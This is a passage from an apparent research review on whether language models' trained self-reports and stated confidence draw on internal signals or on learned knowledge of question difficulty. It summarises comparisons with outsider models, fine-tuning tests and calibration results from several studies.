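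Some of Geiping's questions are harder for an outsider to answer. Many recent models contain groups of subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Geiping trains models to name the expert that the router ranked highest in a given layer. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, and its visible output doesn't reveal the choice. An outsider trained on the same examples might still learn which experts usually handle which words, so even this task needs a comparison with an outsider.

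### Internal signal or knowledge of what is hard

Training a model to state its confidence could improve its calibration by teaching it to use an internal signal, such as its stored assessment of an answer, or by teaching it which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. In the second case, it might state 30% whenever someone asks for the birth year of a minor politician, without using anything about the particular answer.

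| Control | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the same data | *Looking Inward* | Most models predicted their own short replies better, but Llama had no advantage in predicting whether a challenge would change its answer |
| | *Would this change your answer?* | No self-advantage |
| | *Generalized Correctness Models* | No self-advantage |
| Behaviour changed after training | *Looking Inward* | Predictions partly followed the new behaviour |
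| New domains | Li and colleagues | Calibration and ranking improved |
| | Damani and colleagues | Calibration and ranking improved |
| | *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Calibration improved, but ranking got worse without reinforcement learning |
| | *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Ranking improved slightly |

Experiments that train another model on the same data suggest that trained confidence reflects knowledge of which questions are difficult. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B learned to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers also trained a single Qwen3-8B model on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted each model's mistakes better than a copy trained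 only on that model's answers, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Other models' mistakes therefore helped predict which questions a model would get wrong.

An equal score doesn't prove that a model has no information of its own, because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that three models' results agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal states or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own states generally gave little or no advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the advantage was about 5% for facts and zero for mathematics.

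That figure probably overstates the advantage. The outside classifier had learned signs that its own model would succeed, and on these questions those signs lead to wrong predictions. Still, the gap would be hard to explain if the states held no model-specific information about success. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this information comes from whether the model retrieved a fact. But they used classifiers to read it, and a model trained to report on itself might not use the same information.

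Changing a model's behaviour after training tests the link more directly. *Looking Inward* fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. Where the model's behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model relying on a memorised description of its old behaviour would have kept predicting that behaviour. Naphade and colleagues' test with arbitrary first words supports the same conclusion, although they limited Qwen3-8B's predictions to the 50 possible labels.

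The equivalent test for confidence would be to teach a trained model new facts without further confidence training. If it still stated 30% for a birth year it now gets right every time, its stated confidence would be based on what it had learned about such questions. If its stated confidence rose, the report would depend on something that changed along with its knowledge. Damani and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may already encourage this dependence, because the model's accuracy changes throughout training and its stated confidence has to change with it.

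Success in new domains is weaker evidence, since some signs of difficulty, such as obscure names, appear in many kinds of question. ConfTuner's results also depended on the training data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.23 on HotpotQA and fell from 0.13 to 0.08 on mathematics. If the model had learned to report a single internal signal with a fixed meaning, its calibration should have transferred better.
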